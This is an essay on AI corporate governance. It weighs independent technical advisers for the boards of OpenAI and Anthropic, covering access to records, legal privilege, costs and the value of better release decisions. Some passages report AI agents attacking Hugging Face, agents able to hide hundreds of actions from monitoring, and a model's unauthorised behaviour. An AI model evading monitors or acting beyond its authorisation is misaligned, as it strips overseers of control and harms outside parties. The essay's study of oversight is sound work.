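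Gujarat's central pool suggests another approach, in which AI companies pay into a common fund that pays every adviser the same fee. No company could then reward a friendly adviser with more money. Assigning advisers at random would protect their independence further, but directors might then get someone they did not trust or whose expertise did not fit the model. The fund could instead keep a list of qualified advisers and let each committee choose from it. If the companies controlled the fund, though, they could influence every adviser on the list.

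A second adviser would catch some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer if the two share mistaken beliefs. If each adviser misses a certain kind of fault 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9 per cent of the time. If half of each adviser's misses come from a belief they share, both miss it about 18 per cent of the time. The second adviser should therefore come from a different part of the field, or from outside it. Two permanent advisers would cost twice as much as one and double the number of outsiders who know the company's secrets.

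Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would be cheaper. Another expert could re-examine one in five of the adviser's opinions, chosen at random after the adviser had signed them. An adviser who softened ten opinions would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one re-examined.

The last remedy is to let advisers publish their disagreement if the board overrules them on a serious risk. US rules for financial auditors come close to this. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent disagreements between them, and the auditor writes a letter saying whether the company's account is correct. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI show how a safety adviser could do this without revealing secrets. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.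 However, directors and managers may say less in front of an adviser who might go public, and some boards would refuse to hire one on those terms.

### Advisers who exaggerate danger

An adviser can also exaggerate danger to look independent. Clearing a model that later causes a disaster will hurt an adviser's reputation more than objecting to one that proves harmless, because the directors may decide that they were lucky rather than that the adviser was wrong.

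A board learns less from each warning when its adviser warns too readily. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a careful adviser warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Half of those warnings are correct. An adviser anxious to seem tough might warn about 95 per cent of the dangerous models but also 40 per cent of the safe ones. Only about a fifth of those warnings would be correct, and directors would soon learn to ignore them all, including the correct ones.

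Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus for accuracy, not for finding violations. A board could similarly ask its adviser for predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as whether a stronger set-up will push a model's score past a threshold. The Brier score, a common way to grade such predictions, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an adviser believes the chance is 30 per cent and says so, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If the adviser claims 80 per cent to sound tough, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. Over a few dozen predictions, the directors would see whether their adviser tended to exaggerate or to reassure. They would still have to assume that an adviser who is honest about test scores is equally honest about the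 chance of a disaster, because no one can score disaster predictions in the same way.

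## Can advisers see enough without leaking secrets?

The records that would answer an adviser's question about a model are often the ones the company most wants to protect, because a rival could copy them or a criminal could use them. The board has to decide how much its adviser needs to see.

### Six levels of access

The table applies six levels of access to the imaginary biology test, in which the model scored 66 per cent against a threshold of 70.

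| What the adviser gets | What they could verify | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | Whether the conclusion fits the published threshold | Embarrassment, and perhaps a fall in the share price |
| The full report | The final score, the number of questions and the margin of error | Early news of an unreleased model's abilities |
| Raw logs and transcripts | The scores from every round, excluded runs, and signs of refusal or cheating | Possibly instructions for making a pathogen, and written reasoning that rivals could train their own models on |
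| Queries to the model | Whether better tools push the score past 70 | A thief with the adviser's password could use an unreleased model |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The same thief could get help with an attack |
| Internal messages and staff interviews | Why the testers stopped, and who objected | Trade secrets and private complaints, after which employees might stop talking |

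These levels are only roughly in order of risk. A rival might learn more from internal messages than from a few queries to a model, but a version of the model without safeguards is more dangerous to the public. When management refuses access, directors should ask whether it fears helping rivals or endangering the public.

Outside evaluators have already worked at several of these levels. To review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages left out of the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Transcripts tend to be more sensitive. METR's public account of GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, though METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected the account's conclusions.

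Anthropic has gone further since October 2026 by giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrower questions and need approval to publish.

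Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This greatly limits what the public can learn from an evaluator. In its November report on Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An adviser's report to the board would not need those redactions, because directors are allowed to see the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full audit reports even when the public gets a shortened version.

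Model architecture is the hardest case because it can be both important to safety and a company's most valuable secret. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". An adviser who could not see the design could still plant 100 examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitoring caught. This would test the current model but give little warning about the next design.

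For most decisions, advisers need the raw logs, private interviews and the right to order new tests. They rarely need their own login to a version of the model without safeguards, because they can watch employees run it. Even very deep access would not rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and they think the top two, which rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible.

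### Do directors' rights extend to their advisers?

Delaware judges have called a director's right to company information "essentially unfettered". A company that refuses a director's request to inspect records under section 220 must prove that the director's purpose is improper. The section expressly lets shareholders inspect records through a lawyer or other agent, but it does not mention agents for directors.

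California's law is clearer. It gives directors an "absolute right" to inspect records, lets them send an agent, and is written to cover companies incorporated in other states that have their main office in California, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. However, Delaware courts usually hold that Delaware law governs the internal affairs of Delaware companies, so directors could not count on the California rule.

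The board can avoid this uncertainty by passing a resolution that gives the adviser the same access as the directors. The resolution should mention tests as well as records, because a right to inspect "books and records" does not obviously include a right to run a model. Directors have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so the adviser should sign a confidentiality agreement before getting access.

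### When a court asks for the adviser's report

An adviser's report could become evidence against the company. California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state later complained that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information and redacted messages. A similar subpoena could cover a memo in which a board adviser criticised the company's monitoring.

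Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, such as test logs. A machine-learning expert is not a lawyer, but privilege may cover one whom lawyers hire to help them give legal advice. Whether to release a model is mostly a business question, so privilege may not cover an expert's advice about it.

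In 2019, a hacker stole data on more than 100 million people from Capital One. The bank's lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant's report was legally protected because it was prepared for a lawsuit. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

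A committee can also lose privilege by sharing its findings with the wrong people. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), a special committee at the chip maker Maxim investigated whether the company had backdated share options to make them more valuable. The committee's lawyers presented the findings to the full board, which included directors accused in the lawsuit, and those directors' personal lawyers attended. Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that this waived privilege over the committee's communications with its lawyers about the investigation, because the accused directors had received the findings as defendants and used them in their own defence. The judge later stressed that his ruling depended on these facts.

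An AI company's safety committee would face the same danger if it investigated the chief executive's handling of an attack and then briefed the chief executive with the executive's personal lawyer in the room. To reduce that danger, the committee could exclude personal lawyers and discuss the repairs it wants rather than its legal advice. It could also exclude the chief executive. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court recognised that a board can openly form a special committee whose lawyers advise only that committee.

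The adviser should not send routine technical questions through lawyers just to keep the answers privileged, because this wastes time. The adviser should write each opinion on the assumption that a court may read it, and the lawyers should put their legal advice in a separate document.

### Inside information and rival clients

Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, advisers to its board must also obey insider trading law. An adviser who learns that Anthropic will delay a major model, for example, knows something that could move the share price. US law treats consultants who receive such information for their work as temporary insiders, who may not trade on it or pass it to someone who might. Anthropic may still share it with them, because the rule against disclosing market-moving news selectively exempts people who agree to keep it confidential.

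The adviser could also misuse this information without trading Anthropic's shares. In 2016 a manager at the drug company Medivation learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and he bought options on a similar company whose shares then rose. In 2024 a federal jury found him liable for insider trading. An adviser who knew about Anthropic's delay could similarly bet on a rival or a chip maker, so the board should require the adviser to get approval before trading in any AI-related company.

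Advisers who serve two rival companies have a different problem. Suppose an adviser discovers at the first company a way for AI agents to hide their actions from monitoring, and suspects that the second has the same weakness. Warning the second company could reveal the first one's secret, but saying nothing would leave the second exposed. The adviser could test the second company's systems for the weakness without saying where the idea came from, provided the contract with the first company lets them reuse general methods.

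Law firms often handle conflicts between clients by assigning a separate team to each. A small evaluation group may not have enough people for that. If it serves two rivals anyway, both boards should know, and its contracts should forbid it from passing on release dates or other commercial plans. Sharing those plans could also raise antitrust problems.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

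OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang shows how hard it can be for employees to know what they may tell an outsider. In September 2026, company investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The investigation followed The Information's story about Astra's design.

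OpenAI suspected three people of leaking secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the news site The Information.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also told the Journal, as cited by Hindustan Times,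 that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, says the company told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

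Wang gives a different account. She says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. It may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. In a letter to the board and its safety committee, the researchers urged OpenAI to set clear rules for contact with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, as METR was among the four assessors it announced in November.

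The dispute also reached Congress. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Would a protected channel have helped?

A protected channel to a board adviser could have helped with one of the disagreements behind the dispute. Korbak had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. An adviser who could see the disputed records could have told the directors whether METR needed them, without giving any of them to METR.

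But the channel would not have replaced all the researchers' outside contacts. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, so he needed to discuss the idea outside OpenAI. He says he had authorisation to share it with Greenblatt, and that he also discussed it with an OpenAI board member. The channel would not have helped Wang much if the dispute was about email.

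Access to the board does not by itself protect an employee. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this claim credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

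With a stronger channel, management could still suspend a suspected leaker's access immediately, but the committee's lawyers would review the evidence before the company dismissed anyone who had recently used the channel. Such a review could have reassured other employees if OpenAI's account is right, while the directors might have stopped the dismissals if the researchers are right. Some employees might use the channel to delay a dismissal they deserved, so the review should have a short deadline, such as ten days.

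Employees would also need to know who could repeat what they said. Mowshowitz reports that, under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A board adviser could tell the directors about an employee's concern without naming the employee or asking management to confirm it.

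### Every extra reader is a risk

Management can argue that even honest advisers create a security risk. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI has reason to worry about spies. The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a person accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings. Companies also fear that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals.

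An extra reader matters less when more people already know the secret. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 employees can read a test report, adding three advisers raises the expected number of leaks from 5 to 5.015 a year. If only 20 people know a new architecture, adding three advisers raises it from 0.1 to 0.115, an increase of 15 per cent. The true increase could be larger, because an adviser who sees several departments' secrets is an attractive target for spies.

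Management has a strong case for restricting access to a few secrets but a weak one for withholding ordinary test records. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses.

### Ways to reduce the risk

The adviser could read the most sensitive records only on company premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial of this kind from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. The researchers still found several new weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

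The reviewers gave OpenAI their full 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. A board adviser could give the full report to the directors. Employees might be reluctant to speak in front of an escort, so the company should let the adviser interview them without one.

The board could also show each adviser only the secrets they need for their work. A biologist who checks a pathogen test does not need to know the model's architecture. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of an audit team, or having AI summarise material too sensitive to share. If the company's own model writes the summaries, the adviser should check a random sample against the originals.

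Background checks could reveal advisers' conflicts of interest or criminal records. US government clearances are more thorough, but only the government grants them, and they can take months. Clearances would be most useful when a test involves classified information about weapons. For other work, the committee could have an outside firm do background checks. If management ran the checks, it could reject an inconvenient adviser by calling them a security risk.

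The confidentiality agreement should cover specific kinds of information, such as architecture, dangerous instructions and customer data. If it covers everything the adviser learns, management could use it to suppress an embarrassing finding. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a useful model. According to NDTV, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly question the redactions.

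### What if the board ignores a warning?

An adviser who loses an argument should normally stay silent in public, since the directors may have good reasons to disagree. For a serious danger, the contract could set out a route in advance:

1. The adviser gives the committee a written warning, and the committee answers in writing within five days.
2. If the danger remains, the adviser takes the warning to all the independent directors and, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
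3. The adviser may then report it confidentially to a named public authority, such as a state attorney general.
4. As a last resort, the adviser may resign and say publicly that they advised against the decision, without revealing technical details.

US law partly protects this route. A company may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop anyone reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of a listed company's contractors.

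But a board that knowingly accepts a high risk may not have broken any law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more useful in that situation. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company with authority to act. The employees must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law does not list journalists or outside research groups as recipients.

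SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an outside consultant is probably not protected. The adviser could become an employee, but that would make them more dependent on the company. The contract could instead promise that the company will not sue an adviser who follows the agreed route in good faith, and that it will pay the rest of their fees. The contract could not stop other AI companies from refusing to hire them afterwards.

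## Would the advice change decisions enough to justify its cost?

A small team of board advisers would cost very little compared with a frontier AI developer's revenue. The figures in this budget are illustrative.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five experts at $800,000 each | $4 million |
| Computing for new tests | $2 million |
| Security and legal work | $1 million |
| Total | $7 million |

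The team would cost about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's reported revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was about $33 billion. thezvi calculates from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic, with roughly 5,300 employees, takes in more than $6.6 million a year per employee, which is about what the whole team would cost.

The assumed salary of $800,000 may be too low. In their coverage of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Josh Achiam, a former safety researcher there, had sold more than $10 million of its shares and still held millions more. An adviser on $800,000 would need more than 12 years to earn $10 million. Achiam joined in 2017, when OpenAI had about 50 staff, so few recruits today can expect to do as well. But an adviser barred from owning shares would probably want a higher salary instead. Paying five experts $2 million each would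 raise the budget to $13 million, still only 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's nine-month revenue.

The $2 million for computing could run out quickly. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1 per cent. If each attempt at a long task cost $500, one such test would cost $150,000, and the budget would pay for 13 a year.

The advisers would also take up employees' time. Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. If each spent one hour of a 40-hour week answering the advisers' questions, the total would equal the work of about five full-time employees, the same number as on the advisory team.

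A developer with revenue of $100 million would find the same team much harder to afford, because it would cost 7 per cent of that revenue. The developer could instead hire one part-time adviser, or share a team with other small companies if they could agree on how to protect their secrets.

### Five models in sixteen weeks

Anthropic announced five models in the 16 weeks between 9 June and 28 September 2026. If one team spent three weeks reviewing each model, the reviews would take 15 weeks, leaving one week for everything else, such as finding out which training runs nobody was monitoring. If two models were ready at the same time, one would have to wait three weeks or be released without a full review.

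Even three weeks may be too short for a review. According to evaluators' voluntary standard, a test often needs at least 20 working days, or four weeks. Five reviews of that length, done one after another, would take 20 weeks.

Delaying a model's release could cost a company far more than the advisers' pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, a three-week delay would cost almost $200 million, or 28 times the advisers' yearly budget, though some customers would buy later. Managers who object to the cost of the proposal therefore have a much better argument about delay than about salaries.

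A board can avoid most of this delay if its advisers comment on the test plan while the model is still in training and read the results as they arrive. The board could also reserve full reviews for the models that matter most. Two three-week reviews and three one-week checks would take nine of the 16 weeks. The safety committee would have to choose which models got the full review, because managers in a hurry could describe a large change as a minor update.

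### Who would do the work?

Boards would find it harder to recruit good advisers than to pay them. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If each of their boards hired five experts, they would need 30 people. If Andrew Freedman's estimate of only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide is right, the boards would need to hire roughly one expert from each.

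Hiring these advisers could weaken the outside testing that directors and the public rely on. METR, which depends mainly on donations, already competes with AI companies for staff, and it would also have to compete with boards offering $800,000. A tester who left METR to advise a board would write mostly for a few directors, whereas METR can publish much of what it finds.

The companies employ many of the people with the right skills, and former employees would know where to look for problems. But a waiting period would exclude those who left recently, and many former employees would have to sell their shares. Boards could fill some of the gap with statisticians from drug trials or security experts from banks, though they would take months to learn the field. For the first year or two, a realistic team might have two specialists in AI evaluation and three people from other professions.

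### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

A more serious objection is that directors already have the information they need to stop a release but lack the power or the will. If so, an adviser would only give them a better account of a danger they would accept anyway.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and other investors also pressed the board to take him back. The board did so after four days. Stokel-Walker concludes that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look.

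The old directors already had doubts about safety. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that former board members and an employee said in evidence for Musk's case that they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. But the directors could not run the company without its staff and its investors' money. Lopatto and Field noted that Microsoft had provided more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's initial investment but lacked a majority on the board. Microsoft's influence in November 2023 did not depend on board votes.

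An adviser might still have strengthened the directors' position. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave the public no example. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The allegation is unproven, but an adviser with access to the records could probably have found out within a day or two whether the review had taken place. If Molo is right, the directors could have shown employees a specific, documented falsehood, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about candour.

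It might not have been enough. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on the company's success, and some admired Altman whatever the board thought of him.

The dismissal is also an extreme test of a board's power. Few employees would resign over a three-week delay to one model. Kolter says his committee has often delayed releases just by asking for more data. A committee that can do this has some power, and an adviser could help it ask better questions.

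### Directors on both OpenAI boards

The OpenAI foundation's safety committee is supposed to ignore profit when it judges safety. But until Paul Christiano arrived in September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain.

The campaign regards a majority of the directors as entangled with OpenAI's business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. The agreements with the attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

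A director can feel this conflict without being greedy. The foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. A director who cares about curing diseases may find it hard to accept that loss to guard against a risk nobody can measure precisely.

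If the other three members OpenAI named in 2024 are still on the committee, directors who serve on both boards hold three of its five votes. Those three could then outvote Kolter and Christiano even if both were certain that a model was dangerous. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade one of the three, and an independent expert's opinion could help, since a lawyer or a retired general may hesitate to side with them against the company's chief scientist. The opinion would not help if all three had already decided that the model should go ahead.

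### The founders' votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters through one special share. Each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of them is enough, four people can outvote all the public shareholders.

The founders cannot decide by themselves whether to release a model. Shareholders do not vote on releases, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls four of the seven board seats. The directors in those seats could delay a release over the objections of the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it has to act through the directors it elects.

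But the directors' authority has limits. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that such release decisions go to the board. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The directors could probably block one release safely, but if they blocked every release for a year, the founders and employees might change the rules.

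An adviser's influence also depends on whether Anthropic's leaders want to slow down. The prospectus warns investors that the company's public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts the shares in the near term. However, thezvi takes the document as a whole to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, an adviser might persuade the directors to add a safeguard or postpone a launch for two weeks, but probably not to give up a model that a competitor was about to match.

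### What directors can later deny

Supporters of independent advice can reply that a written warning makes inaction riskier for reluctant directors. Without one, directors can say after a disaster that management told them the model was below the threshold and that they had no reason to doubt it. They lose that excuse if the minutes contain a dated memo in which their own expert explained why the test had probably missed the danger. The memo could also count against them in a lawsuit over their duty of oversight.

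At OpenAI, the attorneys general's offices could ask for that memo before any disaster, because the restructuring agreements require leaders of the foundation and the company to meet with them regularly. An official who knew the committee had an adviser could ask whether the adviser had objected to any release since the last meeting. Directors who expect that question have a reason to address an objection, or at least to write down a good argument for overruling it.

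The advice can improve a decision only if the adviser objects. A favourable opinion can protect directors who make a bad decision, because Delaware law shields those who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care. Goldman Sachs's opinion that the Southern Peru deal was fair helped a committee to approve it, though the price was more than a billion dollars too high. An AI developer's board could use an adviser in the same way to justify an unsafe release, and the public might trust the release more because an independent expert had approved it.

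Some favourable opinions contain almost no information. If one model in ten is too dangerous to release, and an adviser clears 95 per cent of the safe models and 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent. A stricter adviser, who clears the same share of safe models but only 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, would lower it to 2.3 per cent. The two advisers might word their opinions identically, and directors could honestly rely on either.

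Directors could also keep consulting experts until one gave them the answer they wanted. If each expert has a 30 per cent chance of clearing a dangerous model, and they judge independently, a board that consults up to three has a 66 per cent chance of finding one who approves. To prevent this, the committee should choose its adviser before the results arrive and keep every opinion it receives. The adviser should also list what they did not check, so that nobody can present approval of a biology test as approval of the whole model.

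Boards that lack the will to act may need a binding rule more than advice. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked four AI companies to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not selected. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Her answer leaves the judgement with OpenAI, though she also accepted that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to guarantee safety.

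A binding rule removes the need for courage, but someone still has to decide what counts as failing. Google's Alice Friend told the same hearing that science cannot yet assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. A rule based on a test score would therefore stop some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. An adviser could help the directors judge the borderline cases.

### Would managers become less candid?

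Melvin Eisenberg feared in the 1970s that giving boards their own staff would turn directors and managers into adversaries. A head of testing who knows that an expert will check every sentence may leave out a doubt they would have mentioned to a friendly committee. They may also hold difficult discussions by telephone, leaving no written record for the expert to read.

The directors would lose something only if they could have used that candour. As an invented example, suppose the testers have ten serious doubts about a result. With no adviser, they write down all ten, but the directors understand the importance of only three. With an adviser, the testers become cautious and write down six. The adviser explains those six and discovers one of the other four, so the directors understand seven. The directors would be worse off only if the testers became so guarded that the adviser could find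 and explain fewer than three.

A committee with two experts of its own, such as OpenAI's, has more to lose. If Kolter and Christiano would have understood eight of the ten doubts unaided, an adviser who caused the same loss of candour would leave the committee understanding only seven. The objection that an adviser would silence managers is therefore stronger at a company the better its directors already understand what managers tell them. The objection also depends on managers being candid now, which OpenAI's former directors dispute.

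Testers will hide doubts from an adviser who uses each one to embarrass them in front of the board. The adviser could show testers a draft before the board sees it, correct any mistakes, and credit them for the weaknesses they reported themselves. The adviser should be hardest on weaknesses that testers knew about and left out, so that testers who want to avoid trouble have a reason to write their doubts down.

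### Has independent advice changed a decision?

There is good evidence that outside experts can change what a company does, but much less evidence that they change what a board does. Pfizer stopped its torcetrapib trial on its monitoring committee's recommendation, but there is no sign that the recommendation changed the directors' minds. In the M&F Worldwide buyout, a committee with its own bankers refused $24 a share and got $25, but it might have refused the first offer without them. BP's board listened to its safety experts for years, but no public record shows that it reversed a major decision on their advice.

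Boards rarely publish what they would have decided without an adviser, so it's hard for outsiders to find cases where the advice changed a decision. A safety committee could collect the evidence itself. Each director would write down whether they would release the model, and on what conditions, before hearing the adviser and again afterwards. After a year, the committee could see how often the advice had changed a vote or added a condition, and whether later tests had supported the change. Directors might dislike leaving a record of their first impressions, but it would be better evidence of the adviser's value than a feeling that the meetings had been useful.

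### Who delayed the releases of 2026?

No public account shows that a board, rather than management, delayed a particular AI release in 2026. The closest cases are the two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested, but their dates are not public, so both requests may have come before 2026.

OpenAI's best-known delays in 2026 came from inside the company. In August, it slowed development of Astra after internal tests could not rule out a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) attributes this to the company's Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers were worried, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour,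 and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither report mentions the directors, though they may have been involved privately.

These delays weaken the case for an adviser. Employees saw a problem, management listened, and the company gave up a planned release. If that happened every time, a board adviser would mostly confirm what managers had already decided.

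But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be careful. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face and a week after it paused training of its most advanced models. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Managers may be less willing to disappoint customers after a quiet year, when a competitor has just released something better. The researchers also noticed the problem with Astra, whereas nobody in management noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An adviser would be most useful when staff had missed a danger, or when managers had heard about it and wanted to go ahead anyway.

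### How often would a warning have to work?

An adviser improves a release decision only if management was about to make a mistake, the adviser notices it, and the directors act on the warning. If one release in 20 is a serious mistake, the adviser notices half of these, and the directors act on half of all warnings, the advice would correct one decision in 80. At Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, about 16 releases a year, that would be one corrected decision every five years, and the advisers would cost $35 million over that time.

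If the directors acted on only one warning in ten, the advice would correct one decision in 400. The company would then wait 25 years for a corrected decision and pay its advisers $175 million over that time.

Unnecessary delays would add much more to the cost. Suppose the directors who act on half of all warnings also order two needless three-week delays a year, at nearly $200 million each. Over five years, the total cost comes to about $2 billion for one corrected decision. The less responsive directors would order only one needless delay every two and a half years, but they would also correct only one decision every 25 years, so each correction would still cost about $2.1 billion. With a less responsive board, the company therefore pays about the same for each mistake it avoids but avoids far fewer of them, and a correction that takes 25 years is of little use in a field that changes every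 few months.

Whether $2 billion is too much to pay for each correction depends on the harm it prevents. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an incident that cut its value by 1 per cent would cost shareholders $15 billion. If every mistaken release led to such an incident, the advice would be well worth its cost. If only one in ten did, each correction would save shareholders an average of $1.5 billion, which is less than it cost.

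All of these rates are guesses, and a board would find it hard to improve on them quickly. Even if the advice corrected one decision in 80, a year with 16 reviews would have an 82 per cent chance of no corrections. Directors who dismissed their adviser after one year without a correction would be reacting mostly to chance.

The calculation also covers only shareholders. A model that helped someone spread a dangerous virus could kill people who had never used it or owned shares in its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to consider those people too. If a corrected decision removed even a small chance of thousands of deaths, it could be worth far more than $2 billion, though little of that benefit would appear in the company's accounts.
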